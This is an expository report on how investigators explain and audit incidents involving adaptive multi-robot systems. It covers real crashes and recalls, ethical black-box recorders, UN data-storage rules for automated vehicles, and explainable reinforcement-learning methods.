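# Explaining and Auditing the Decisions of Adaptive Multi-Robot Systems after an Incident

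## What investigators of a multi-robot incident have to find out

A multi-robot system is a group of machines that share a task or a space and adjust to one another, such as carts in a warehouse, a company's robotaxis or drones in a light show. Many such systems are adaptive, meaning that their behaviour changes after deployment because the machines learn from use, store experience or receive new software. An incident is an investigated event in which a system harmed someone or nearly did. Investigators work largely from the record, which is the data the machines and their operators kept about what the system sensed, computed, sent and did.

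Accidents involving many robots at once are newer than accidents involving one. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) names Robert Williams, who died at a Ford casting plant in January 1979, as probably the first fatality in a robot accident. On 21 December 2024, several drones in a swarm lost control and fell during a show at Lake Eola in Orlando, and one hit a child in the face and chest, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, adds that the show used 500 drones, that several had not properly received the file with their flight paths, and that the show's position was seven degrees out of alignment. An investigator who took apart only the drone that hit the child could easily have missed most of these problems.

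### A rack falls in a warehouse

In an invented case, two self-driving carts that carry goods around a warehouse push against the same storage rack at the same moment, and it topples onto a worker. Either push alone would have toppled it. A zone monitor, a program that should have halted both carts, sends no command. Cart A is in the aisle because a planning program has just rerouted it, and cart B is following a route it learned that week. One firm built the carts, another supplied the planner, and a third supplied the monitor. An agent is anything in the system that chooses actions, whether a robot, a planning program or a human supervisor, so this case has at least four agents.

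The double push is unusual. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposal for auditing fleets of robots, compiles 42 public records of robot accidents, and in none of them were two failures each sufficient for the harm. Where several things had gone wrong, all of them were necessary for the accident. The missing halt is much more common. In eleven of the records, someone had omitted or defeated a safeguard, or a supervisor was absent. But these are industrial records going back to 1984, and they probably include few machines that plan and learn together, so they are a weak guide to what fleets will do.

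### Explanation, audit, cause and responsibility

Winfield and colleagues follow aviation in organising accident investigation around three questions: what happened, why, and what to change so that it does not happen again. In the warehouse, asking why can mean asking why cart A pushed the rack, or whether its push made any difference, given that cart B's push would have brought the rack down anyway. The injured worker will also want to know who is accountable, a question that aviation's safety investigators deliberately leave to others.

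Even the sequence of events can be hard to establish. Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016), in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, imagine a cleaning robot alone in a room with a vase. An hour later, the vase is broken. The robot normally bumps into a wall about every 30 seconds, or every 5 seconds in a turn, but the log shows one contact after 15 seconds. The robot therefore hit something unexpected. This was quite likely the vase, but it could also have been a cat that came in through the window, took fright when the robot hit it, and knocked the vase over. Kacianka and colleagues accept that "We do not know" may sometimes be the best available answer.

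Investigators need an explanation of why an agent acted as it did, including what it had sensed and how its policy used that information. A policy is the rule, often a trained neural network, that turns the information an agent has into an action. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the action. A plausible reason that played no part in the action is useless as evidence.

A cause is an action, or a failure to act, that made a difference to the outcome, so investigators have to decide which outcome they are explaining before they look for causes. Winfield and colleagues work through a fictional accident in which an elderly woman, Rose, slips off a chair and her care robot raises no alarm. The investigators find that the robot had nothing to do with the fall. It did contribute to the delay in getting help, because its link to the home's sensors kept dropping out and a cleaner's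 disinfectant had very likely damaged the robot's own sensors. A single verdict on "the accident" would obscure the fact that the robot contributed only to the delay.

An auditor checks the record and the agents' conduct against a stated standard, asking whether the record is complete and unaltered and whether each agent followed the rules that applied to it. The auditor may find a breach that had no effect on the incident, such as a cart speeding in another aisle, or clear an agent whose action was a cause. Someone who merely names a culprit doesn't distinguish between duty, breach, causation, and harm. Du and Chen's method treats these as four separate elements, borrowed from the law of negligence.

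Responsibility falls on people and firms. For the vase, Kacianka and colleagues consider the manufacturer, the supplier of a faulty module, the integrator who put the modules together, and the owner, who may have used the robot against its specifications. They treat legal liability as a separate question for judges. Computer scientists also use "degree of responsibility" to mean a number they calculate from the causes of an event, which can cause confusion. Du and Chen offer such numbers as an input to legal judgment and state explicitly that the numbers do not apportion liability.

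Investigators can sometimes answer the practical question, what to change, without fully answering the others. Rose's investigators put a backup communication link at the top of their list without blaming anybody. In the warehouse, investigators don't need to understand either cart's policy to see that bolting the rack to the floor might have prevented the injury.

### From sensor to movement

Winfield and colleagues describe every intelligent robot as having three parts: sensors, a decision process, and actuators (the motors that carry out its commands). Engineers have traditionally divided the decision process into modules. One recognises objects, another predicts where they will go, another plans a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Because each module passes its result to the next, each can leave a readable record.

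Such traces helped investigators reconstruct the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The vehicle combined radar, camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It detected Herzberg but changed its classification of her several times and failed to predict that her path would cross its lane (Fortune, 2019). It identified a bicycle moving into its path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely. The design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, according to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). An investigator can therefore identify both the step that failed and the design choice behind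 it.

Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is useful evidence about what to change, but it concerns a different program. Investigators have to use the old program's record to explain why it behaved as it did.

Many newer systems leave no such steps to read. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift over the past decade towards end-to-end models, in which a single trained network turns raw sensor data and the vehicle's own motion into a driving decision. Such a network may have no module that outputs a label such as "bicycle". Some developers add a predicted map of the surroundings or written reasoning, but Gagvani and colleagues point out that neither identifies the internal features the planner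 used to choose its path.

They tried to find those features in a small planner with a single camera. A second network re-expressed the planner's internal activity as a limited number of features, and groups of these matched the intended route (left, right or straight on) with 98.3% accuracy. That accuracy is less impressive because the planner receives the intended route as an input. Turning individual features up or down gave stronger evidence, since it shifted the planned path and the braking in predictable ways. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies the same kind of tool to single decisions and traces the features back to regions of the camera image. This work requires a model that the researcher can open and rerun, and an outside investigator may not have the model or may have the wrong version.

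### What changes before anyone examines the machine

Having the right version is a real difficulty with adaptive systems, and how it arises depends on how the system adapts.

When robots learn in use, their policies change. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes collective learning across 96 robots. One run included 9,834 trials, with about 65 robots working at a time, and produced 30 faults on 22 of the robots. If robots pool what they learn, one robot's behaviour may depend on another's earlier failures, and the robot that did the harm will not hold the whole history of its own policy. Cart B may also go on learning after the rack falls, perhaps from the collision itself. If it does, and nobody saved a copy of its policy at the time, a test the following week will examine a different policy from the one running when the rack fell.

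Stored experience, such as maps and traffic statistics, can change while the policy stays the same. Suppose the planner rerouted cart A because its figures showed congestion elsewhere. If investigators run the same planner the next morning, when the figures include a closed aisle and a day of diverted traffic, it may choose another route and so give them the wrong answer, even though they are running the right program. Such data can go out of date within hours. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones struck the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, the second while the crane's operator was still looking into the first strike. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, the crane had gone up between 7:30 and 8:00 that morning and the first drone hit it at 9:49. A map from the day before would not have shown the crane, whether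 or not maps played a part in the crash.

A fleet-wide software update can remove evidence from every vehicle at once. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported an example in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Its vehicles had a feature meant to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the vehicles predicted other road users' behaviour, that feature could cause a robotaxi waiting for a school bus, with the bus's red lights flashing or its stop arm out, to drive on as if it were in the way. The first known case came on 22 September. Engineers found the fault in October, and Waymo replaced the software in all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last vehicle was updated, so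 testing a vehicle from the fleet that day would not have tested the faulty release.

In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had adequately fixed the defect, and said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported the repair complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The NTSB is also investigating. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman estimated that its final report would likely take 12 to 24 months, which is long enough for a fleet to go through many releases.

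### What interaction adds

Each robot acts on its own picture of the scene, and these pictures can differ even if no sensor has failed. *A Visual Analytics Approach to Debugging Cooperative, Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems' Worldviews* (2020) shows how much work it can take to compare them. The engineers in that study opened three or four windows of message logs for each robot, put a colleague in front of each robot's screen, and had everyone shout out what they were seeing. They had to know whether the pictures agreed before they could judge how the team of robots was performing. In the warehouse, the logs of carts A and B may both show the same aisle as free, but the carts' clocks may give different times for it.

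Agents, including people, also react to one another. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. Three cars passed the bus. The robotaxi sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, the assistant answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence in a preliminary account that left the probable cause open. The sequence alone cannot prove that the wrong answer was decisive, though it appears to have been. An investigator would want to know what the assistant had on screen, whether the passing traffic affected the vehicle's decision, and what the software would have done with a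 "Yes" or with no reply. The driver behind may have been following the robotaxi's lead or may not have noticed the bus.

Robots can influence each other without exchanging messages. If cart A nudges a pallet and cart B steers around it, A has changed B's route, but no communication log will show this. Du and Chen concede that an auditor who has only recorded messages cannot see such effects.

The cart maker can blame the planner for sending cart A into the aisle, the planner's supplier can blame the monitor for failing to halt the cart, and the monitor's supplier can blame what the carts did or did not transmit. Each firm holds part of the record and has a reason to interpret it in its own favour. According to Du and Chen, the operator, the insurer and even the regulator also have someone else to blame.

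### Six views on what to do

There are six broad views on how to deal with these problems, and many people combine them. The oldest is that robots should record more. Winfield and colleagues would give every robot an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for its sensor data, internal state and decisions. Others want the systems to explain themselves, so that investigators don't have to guess the reasons from raw data. Du and Chen, among others, would compute causes by building a formal model of the incident and rerunning it with one action changed, or several together, to see whether the harm still follows. Some engineers would rather limit change, by restricting what a system may learn or update in use and by checking safety rules while it runs. Safety investigators in the aviation tradition examine the organisation, because training, maintenance and management decisions can lead to accidents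 just as a robot's bad policy can. And some lawyers would compensate the injured worker without a full explanation, since investigators may never find one.

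## Fitting every robot with a data recorder

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They argued that investigators need this recorder to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, that accountability depends on this discovery, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without the recorder.

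Their argument is strongest where a decision leaves no physical trace. An engineer can still examine a bent axle a week after a crash, but a robot's reason for turning left exists only in its memory, which the robot may soon overwrite. Witnesses can't supply that reason, because they see only how the robot moved. In the fictional case, Rose remembers nothing after slipping, her neighbour was too shocked to notice much, and a paramedic saw the robot moving about aimlessly. Data from the robot's ethical black box show that it had been losing its connection to the home's hub on and off for 24 hours, including when Rose fell, and had asked aloud several times for help with it. Without a recorder, Winfield and colleagues point out, the family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill, and the manufacturer might not have the data.

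Investigators can sometimes reconstruct an accident in detail without a standard recorder. They did so for the Tempe crash, probably because developers log their test vehicles heavily for their own purposes. A care robot or warehouse cart in ordinary service may keep much less data. Even the number of robot accidents is uncertain. Winfield and colleagues found 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal, in the US workplace safety regulator's records since 1984, while a US research institute counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015.

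Aviation relies on accident investigators as well as recorders, and the first national agency for investigating air accidents dates from 1915. Flight recorders now collect thousands of parameters and typically hold the last 17 to 25 hours. Airlines themselves investigate hundreds or thousands of smaller incidents a year, and investigators of major accidents may use what they collect only to improve safety, not to punish anyone or support a lawsuit. Robotics has very little of this, and Winfield and colleagues leave open whom one would call after an accident with a home robot. A recorder is of little use if nobody has the job of reading it. The aviation analogy also fits a single machine better than a fleet, because each cart's recorder in the warehouse would cover only what that cart sensed and did, and someone would still have to combine the records.

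### What the recorder stores

Winfield and colleagues describe the ethical black box as a rugged unit that stamps each entry with the date and time and overwrites the oldest entries as it fills up. As an example, they list what it should store for Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors.

| Data stored | Question the data would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Compressed camera images, sound, accelerometer readings, touches on the screen | What could the robot have sensed? |
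| Commands to the motors and sampled positions of the joints | Did the body do what the program ordered? |
| Synthesised speech and screen output | What did people nearby hear and see from the robot? |
| Battery level | Was it short of power? |
| Wi-Fi and internet status | Was it cut off from other systems? |
| Position in the room or building | Where was it at the time? |
| High-level decisions | Which action did the program choose? |
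| Spoken commands, as sound and as the text the robot made of them | Did it mishear? |

Investigators can compare the recorder's entries to narrow down the cause of an incident. If the program ordered an arm to stop and the joint kept moving, the fault is probably mechanical. If the program never gave the order, they have to examine its decision, and then the data the sensors supplied.

In 2022 Winfield and three co-authors turned this idea into a draft open standard, free for any manufacturer to read and use. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), a post by Winfield, reports that the team had by then built recorders for two small robots, e-puck and MIRO. Version 0.1 specifies only which data to save and in what format, leaving the casing, the capacity and the rules of access undecided. Winfield expects the data to help designers find bugs and to help robots answer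 users who ask why they did something. Help with finding bugs gives a firm a commercial reason to fit a recorder even if it never expects an accident.

The Pepper list omits the policy itself, which matters a great deal for adaptive systems. Two carts with identical sensor readings may act differently because they have learned different things, and nobody could explain the difference from a log of readings and decisions alone. The recorder could store a short fingerprint of the policy in use, a number that is computed from the policy file and changes whenever the file does. This would take almost no space, but it would help only if somebody also kept a copy of each version of the policy.

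IEEE 7001, which Winfield helped to write, is a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines separate transparency levels, from 0 to 5, for several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. A buyer could therefore require a high level for investigators without specifying a particular recorder.

### From the record to a finding

A recorder supplies only part of the evidence, so Winfield and colleagues also set out a procedure for investigating accidents. It has the usual four stages: gathering information, analysing the facts, drawing conclusions and, if necessary, putting remedies in place. They analyse the facts using why-because analysis, which Ladkin and others developed for complex systems of people and machines.

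The investigators first establish the facts, including things that should have happened and did not, such as an alarm that nobody raised. Because witnesses can be unreliable, the investigators look for physical or recorded evidence to support their accounts. They then agree on which outcome or outcomes to explain and work backwards, linking each event to those that led to it. They check each link with a counterfactual test, asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. If it would, the earlier event was not a necessary cause.

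Rose's case shows how the test changes the findings. The robot was too far away to hear her, disinfectant had damaged its own sensors, and data from the home's sensors could not reach it over the broken link. Rose had also forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would have made no difference that day, because it signalled the robot through the same home hub. Better hearing or undamaged sensors would not have been enough either, since the robot still could not have raised the alarm without the link. The investigators therefore put a backup link first among their recommendations. They needed the recorder's data to find out that the link had failed, and they also needed to know how the alarm was designed, which a log of one afternoon does not show.

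### A staged accident

Winfield's group has tried the procedure with a real machine, an exoskeleton, which is a powered frame worn on the arms to help with lifting. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, by Winfield, Webb and colleagues, describes an accident that volunteers acted out at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024, as one of a series.

One volunteer played Paul, a warehouse worker wearing the exoskeleton, and another played Mike, the co-worker who supervised him. The others played a second supervisor, a senior manager, a paramedic and an expert from the manufacturer. Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the full scenario. In it, Paul and Mike quarrel and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break, keeps lifting boxes without a supervisor, and drops one on his face. The second supervisor finds him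 unconscious. When the paramedic arrives, the exoskeleton is too stiff for him to move Paul's arm.

Two investigators arrived after the acting ended, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed all six characters and then read the recorder's data. The recorder logged twelve values every second: four readings from sensors on the arm muscles, two decisions to drive the left or right elbow, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

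The witnesses established that there had been two accidents, that the two men had quarrelled and come into physical contact, and that Paul had later broken company rules by not waiting for a supervisor. The recorder could not have shown any of this. It mattered most for the second accident, where the witnesses disagreed. Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding as usual, while the manager thought Paul had been upset and had made a wrong movement. Every recorded value went to zero at the moment of the accident, which pointed to a complete loss of power. The investigators recommended a fail-safe to stop the exoskeleton from freezing under load, a minimum distance for co-workers, and binding instructions to stop work.

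Neither the witness accounts nor the recorder data established whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. The elbow data showed no movement during the scuffle, which suggests that Paul did not push Mike. However, a minor fault that day had kept the recorder from capturing the muscle sensor data, so the investigators could not be confident. Even complete data might have left some doubt, because the readings were a second apart and a shove can be faster than that. A person can also push with a shoulder without moving either elbow.

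The zeros were also ambiguous, since either a dead exoskeleton or a broken recorder might have produced them. Winfield and colleagues therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing only that the robot is powered up and working. If the heartbeat continues while everything else is zero, the fault is probably in the recording. The investigators also wished they had read the data before the interviews, because they could have asked more pointed questions. They had trouble interpreting the data without an exoskeleton expert on the team.

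The trial is good evidence that investigators can use such a recorder, but weaker evidence that they need one, because no second team investigated the same accident without it. Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, also co-wrote the framework that the trial was meant to test. The lost muscle data come closest to a comparison, since they might have helped answer the question that stayed open. The trial also involved one robot with a known design, which is much easier to investigate than a fleet that learns.

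### Recorders in road vehicles

Governments have gone further with road vehicles. Many cars already have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data such as speed and braking around a crash. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rule for these recorders, leaves out the location, information about the driver, and the date and time. The recorders can show how hard a car braked, but they were not designed to show what an automated system had perceived.

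SAE International, an engineering standards body, addressed part of this gap with J3197, a voluntary recommended practice for data loggers in automated vehicles. It defines a minimum set of data and a common format. The logger is meant to supplement the crash recorder.

The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) is the compulsory counterpart in UN rules. Doherty (2021), a co-chair of the responsible UN working group, says in the presentation *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* that its purpose is to record enough for investigators to find out why a crash happened and what state the automated system and the driver were in. The UN first required a DSSAD for automated lane-keeping, under Regulation No. 157. In June 2026, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two instruments that extend the requirement to automated driving in general, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global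 Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26.

Regulation 185 and the GTR have different legal effects. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty under which authorities approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. The GTR also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It is not binding in those countries until they write it into their own law. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comment on the draft, partly to consider how it might relate to future American action.

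Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The treaty notification that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do so, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier date, expecting entry into force in "roughly one month". According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation covers passenger cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. Warehouse carts, care robots and drones fall outside it.

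GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises the two kinds of data that the recorder keeps. The first is a short, time-stamped entry, which the system makes when the automated feature is switched on or off, when the vehicle leaves the conditions the feature was designed for, and when the system falls back to a safer state, for example by stopping. Investigators can use these entries to work out whether a person or the software was driving. The second is a time series, a set of repeated readings of the vehicle's motion and sensor data over a short period, which the vehicle saves only around a triggering event such as a collision.

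The time series includes camera images. A correction of April 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), makes them mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. The vehicle must therefore always hold the latest 7 seconds of images in memory, continually overwriting them. When a trigger occurs, it saves those images and records for 7 more seconds. If no trigger occurs, the rule does not require anyone to keep the images.

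A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 97 metres in seven seconds, so a recording of that length is enough to investigate many collisions. It would probably have been enough in Tempe, where Uber's revised software would have started braking a little over four seconds before the original impact. But the images alone would have shown only a woman crossing with a bicycle, not that the software kept changing its classification of her. To learn that, investigators need the list of objects the software had detected.

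Some incidents take longer to develop than the recorded images can show. In May 2026 Britain's Department for Transport gave the working group an example from an NTSB investigation, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The vehicle issued three stages of warnings before the collision, the first lasting five seconds and the second eight. Seven seconds of images would miss the first warning, so investigators would need a time-stamped entry for each stage.

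According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, investigators retrieve the data through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are stored on the vehicle or elsewhere. The vehicle's display must also give access to the activation and deactivation entries, although data protection limits who may see the times. Data stored elsewhere can survive a fire in the vehicle, but the record may be left with a company that has an interest in the outcome.

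### How much a recorder can keep

A rough calculation shows why the time series are so short. Suppose a robotaxi has eight cameras, each taking ten two-megapixel images a second, with three bytes per pixel. Together they produce 8 × 10 × 2,000,000 × 3 bytes, or 480 megabytes, every second. Compressing the images to a twentieth of their size leaves 24 megabytes a second.

| Data kept | Approximate size |
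|---|---|
| All images from a 20-hour day | 1.7 terabytes |
| Images from one 14-second window | 336 megabytes |
| 500 time-stamped entries a day for six months, at 20 bytes each | 1.8 megabytes |
| The exoskeleton's twelve values, once a second for a year, at 8 bytes each | 3 gigabytes |

On these assumptions, a fleet of 3,067 robotaxis, the number in Waymo's 2025 recall, would produce more than five petabytes (five million gigabytes) of images a day. The time-stamped entries for one vehicle would fit on almost any memory chip. The volume of data therefore justifies keeping images only briefly, but not discarding records of decisions, motor commands or software versions.

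Manufacturers have still objected to the burden, most clearly in an exchange over ordinary crash recorders. In March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, industry representatives opposed raising the rate from two readings a second to ten because of the work involved. Regulators replied that accident reconstruction requires the higher rate, and the working group adopted it. At 50 km/h a car moves almost seven metres between readings at the lower rate and 1.4 metres at the higher one, which could determine whether investigators can tell if it braked before or after a crossing. The extra readings take up very little memory, so the burden must lie mainly in redesigning and testing the units. GlobalAutoRegs reports that authorities and industry still disagreed about the rates for some data that June.

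Industry has a better case on triggers for heavy vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises a paper by OICA and CLEPA, which represent vehicle manufacturers and parts suppliers. The two groups argued that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger if the vehicle must store the resulting time series for several months. If hard braking set off the recorder ten times a day, the images in the calculation above would take up about 600 gigabytes in six months, nearly all of it from uneventful journeys. The two groups preferred to rely on a detected collision, together with the airbag system or some new trigger.

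Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), the announcement of a conference talk in June, says that the resolution of the required images is still undecided and that visual recording is expected to be limited mainly to cameras, partly because of data volume. If so, a camera image of a dark road may show an investigator less than the vehicle detected with lidar or radar.

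### Near misses

A recorder triggered only by collisions will save little about a near miss. In the Austin school bus case, the robotaxi hit nobody, so a collision trigger would have saved no images of the children, the stop arms or the passing cars. Aviation, the model for the whole proposal, depends heavily on studying near misses, because they are much more common than accidents and can reveal the same weaknesses.

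In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, and OICA and CLEPA filed their own position on it, according to working papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the vehicle is closing on it. A car 20 metres from a stationary queue and approaching at 10 metres a second has two seconds left, which may be ordinary if it is about to brake. A low threshold would miss many dangerous moments, and a high one would fill the memory with routine traffic. The measure might also have missed the school bus incident, in which the robotaxi was not heading for a child but one might have stepped out.

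The working group has left near misses to a second phase. Its notes from March 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, include a request to clarify what counts as a near miss and how recording near misses would contribute to safety. Given aviation's experience, the safety benefit seems easier to explain than the definition. The trigger for recording could reasonably include broken traffic rules and requests to a remote assistant, as well as distances.

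### Software without a list of objects

A recorder might store data about objects, such as "cyclist, 30 metres ahead, moving left". Modular software produces these entries anyway, but an end-to-end network may never produce one, in which case the recorder has no entry to copy and more storage won't help. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2025) lists two proposals that the European Commission submitted in March 2025, one on data about objects and another specifically on end-to-end systems.

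According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group approved a definition of "detected objects" in February 2026, but a recorder still cannot save a list that the software does not make. Developers could train the network to output such a list as well. Gagvani and colleagues' warning about predicted maps applies here too, since the network might list a cyclist correctly and still choose its path for other reasons. Alternatively, the recorder could save the network's inputs and outputs, and investigators could run the same version of the network again. They would need the complete inputs, and 14 seconds of reduced camera images may not be enough for a network that also uses lidar or remembers earlier scenes.

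Japan has since collected the views of governments and industry on end-to-end driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the status update, they broadly agree that Regulation 185 applies to end-to-end systems and that regulators should not treat these systems as a special case. This is easier to accept for time stamps and camera images, which do not depend on how the software works inside, than for data about objects. Governments and industry also recognise the importance of explaining the systems' behaviour and finding root causes. Japan proposes to study explainability as a basis for root-cause analysis and corrective action, and the next step could include amending Regulation 185.

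## Making the system explain its own decisions

Even a complete log might show that cart B detected the rack and kept pushing, but not why its learned policy favoured pushing over stopping. Some researchers therefore want robots to give reasons that people can question.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) distinguishes an agent's trace of a task from the account the agent gives. The trace contains the state of the world at each decision, the options the agent considered, its reasons for choosing one, and the results. Few people could digest all of that, so the agent might start with a short answer and add detail on request. The paper borrows three phases of accountability from public administration research: the agent supplies information, the person it answers to asks further questions, and that person reaches a judgment, which may include a remedy.

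The paper illustrates the phases with a fictional earthquake. A robot called S1 is carrying supplies to a zone where another robot, C3, is rescuing casualties. The route is narrow, so S1 gives way and takes another route, accepting an hour's delay. There it meets an obstacle missing from its map and loses several more hours, while the wounded get much worse. The human operator asks S1 why it avoided the direct route, asks C3 why it was in the way, and accepts both answers. The operator then asks why S1 did not request a new aerial survey. S1 replies that its rules allow this only for high-priority missions and only if its map is at least a day old. The mission was high-priority, but the map was two hours old.

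The operator lowers the limit to one hour. A log of S1's movements would have shown the delay and the obstacle, but the operator would probably not have found the rule without asking about something S1 did not do. People have to explain their decisions too. The operator orders more frequent mapping and postpones the drones' maintenance to make time for it. A few days later, several drones stop working, and a supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a maintenance technician.

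The scenario is an argument rather than an experiment, and it makes explanation easy for the robots because S1 follows an explicit rule that it can look up and quote. A policy learned by trial and error usually has no such rule, so someone has to construct the explanation. Researchers have tried four main ways of doing this.

### Heat maps and simplified copies

Explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain policies that an agent has learned by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers designed most of its older tools for a single agent.

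Making a saliency map requires the policy and one recorded input, such as a camera image. Commonly, a program blurs a small patch of the image, runs the policy again and measures how much the policy's score for the chosen action changes. It repeats this for every patch and produces a heat map of the patches that mattered. For cart B, the map might highlight the rack. That would suggest that the rack influenced the action, but would not show whether the policy treated it as an obstacle or as a landmark. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) cites a 2019 analysis of saliency maps called *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. Investigators should likewise use the maps to find possible explanations, not to confirm them.

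To make a simplified copy of the policy, investigators collect many situations, each paired with the action the policy chose, and use a program to fit a small decision tree or a short list of rules to these pairs. People can read the resulting rules, such as "if the aisle ahead is free and the battery is above 20%, go forward". A copy that agrees with the original in 95% of situations may still be wrong about the incident, because accidents tend to happen in unusual situations, which are probably over-represented in the other 5%. Investigators should at least check that the copy chooses the same action as the original did in the incident, though even then it may do so for a different reason.

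### Why robot 2 did not go there

People often want to know why something did not happen. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) calls explanations of the form "Why A but not B?" contrastive. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presented an early method for teams. In its example, two ground vehicles have to cooperate to remove an obstacle, and an answer that doesn't mention the need for cooperation leaves out the main point.

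That method assumed that a single controller ran the whole team. Boggess and colleagues extended the idea to robots that each follow their own policy and see only what is near them. Their program takes the sequence of tasks that each robot completed and merges these sequences into one diagram. Arrows show which tasks came before others, and each task is labeled with the names of the robots that did it. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, their order is uncertain.

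Suppose someone asks why robots 2 and 4 don't do task C when only task A is complete. The program compares that situation with simulated runs in which the two robots did complete task C. It describes each situation by true-or-false features, such as "task B is complete". It then uses a standard algorithm for simplifying logical formulas to find the shortest rule that separates the situation in the question from the successes. A template turns this rule into the answer that task B *may* need to be completed first. The program writes "may" when the diagrams don't determine the order of the tasks.

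Boggess and colleagues tested both the diagrams and the answers on people. In the first study, 20 participants answered questions about which robots did which tasks and in what order. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new diagrams and 3.1 with a separate flowchart for each robot. In the second study, 21 participants predicted what the robots would do, and again did significantly better with the new answers than with the older method. The participants in the first study rated the two formats almost equally even though they had seen their own scores, so people's ratings are a poor guide to how much an explanation has helped them.

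The method did less well in a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, where it produced 153 conditions for when a robot would do a task. All of them were "may" conditions, and there were too many to be of much use. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) raises another problem with the 2022 method, which is that its answers look like explanations of a particular event but describe likely paths. The newer answers also draw on many simulated runs, so they could tell an investigator what the carts usually need before they enter an aisle. The diagram of the tasks completed on the day of the accident would be more useful for explaining what happened that afternoon.

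### Simulating what else could have happened

CEMA is a program that explains why a self-driving car made a particular decision. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down. When a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, CEMA needs the question, the recorded movements of the vehicles, and a model that can simulate what they might do next.

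To explain why a car changed lanes, CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 versions of what follows. To find the purpose of the manoeuvre, it compares the versions in which the car changes lanes with those in which it doesn't, looking at travel time, acceleration, collisions and whether the car reached its goal. To find what prompted the manoeuvre, CEMA fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from the vehicles' behaviour, then ranks the features by their weight in that prediction. This is a looser notion of cause than the formal definitions other researchers use. CEMA then gives the passenger a short answer, that changing lanes will reduce the time to the goal. If the passenger asks why, it adds that the other vehicle is slowing down to turn right.

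CEMA's answers agreed with experts' explanations in four driving scenarios, and CEMA still found the main causes when the researchers raised the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20. The researchers also surveyed 54 people, who wrote their own explanations of the scenarios. In a second survey, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the best human ones. Participants who were asked about their trust in self-driving cars after seeing the explanations reported slightly more trust than those asked before. However, a false explanation could also earn high ratings and increase trust.

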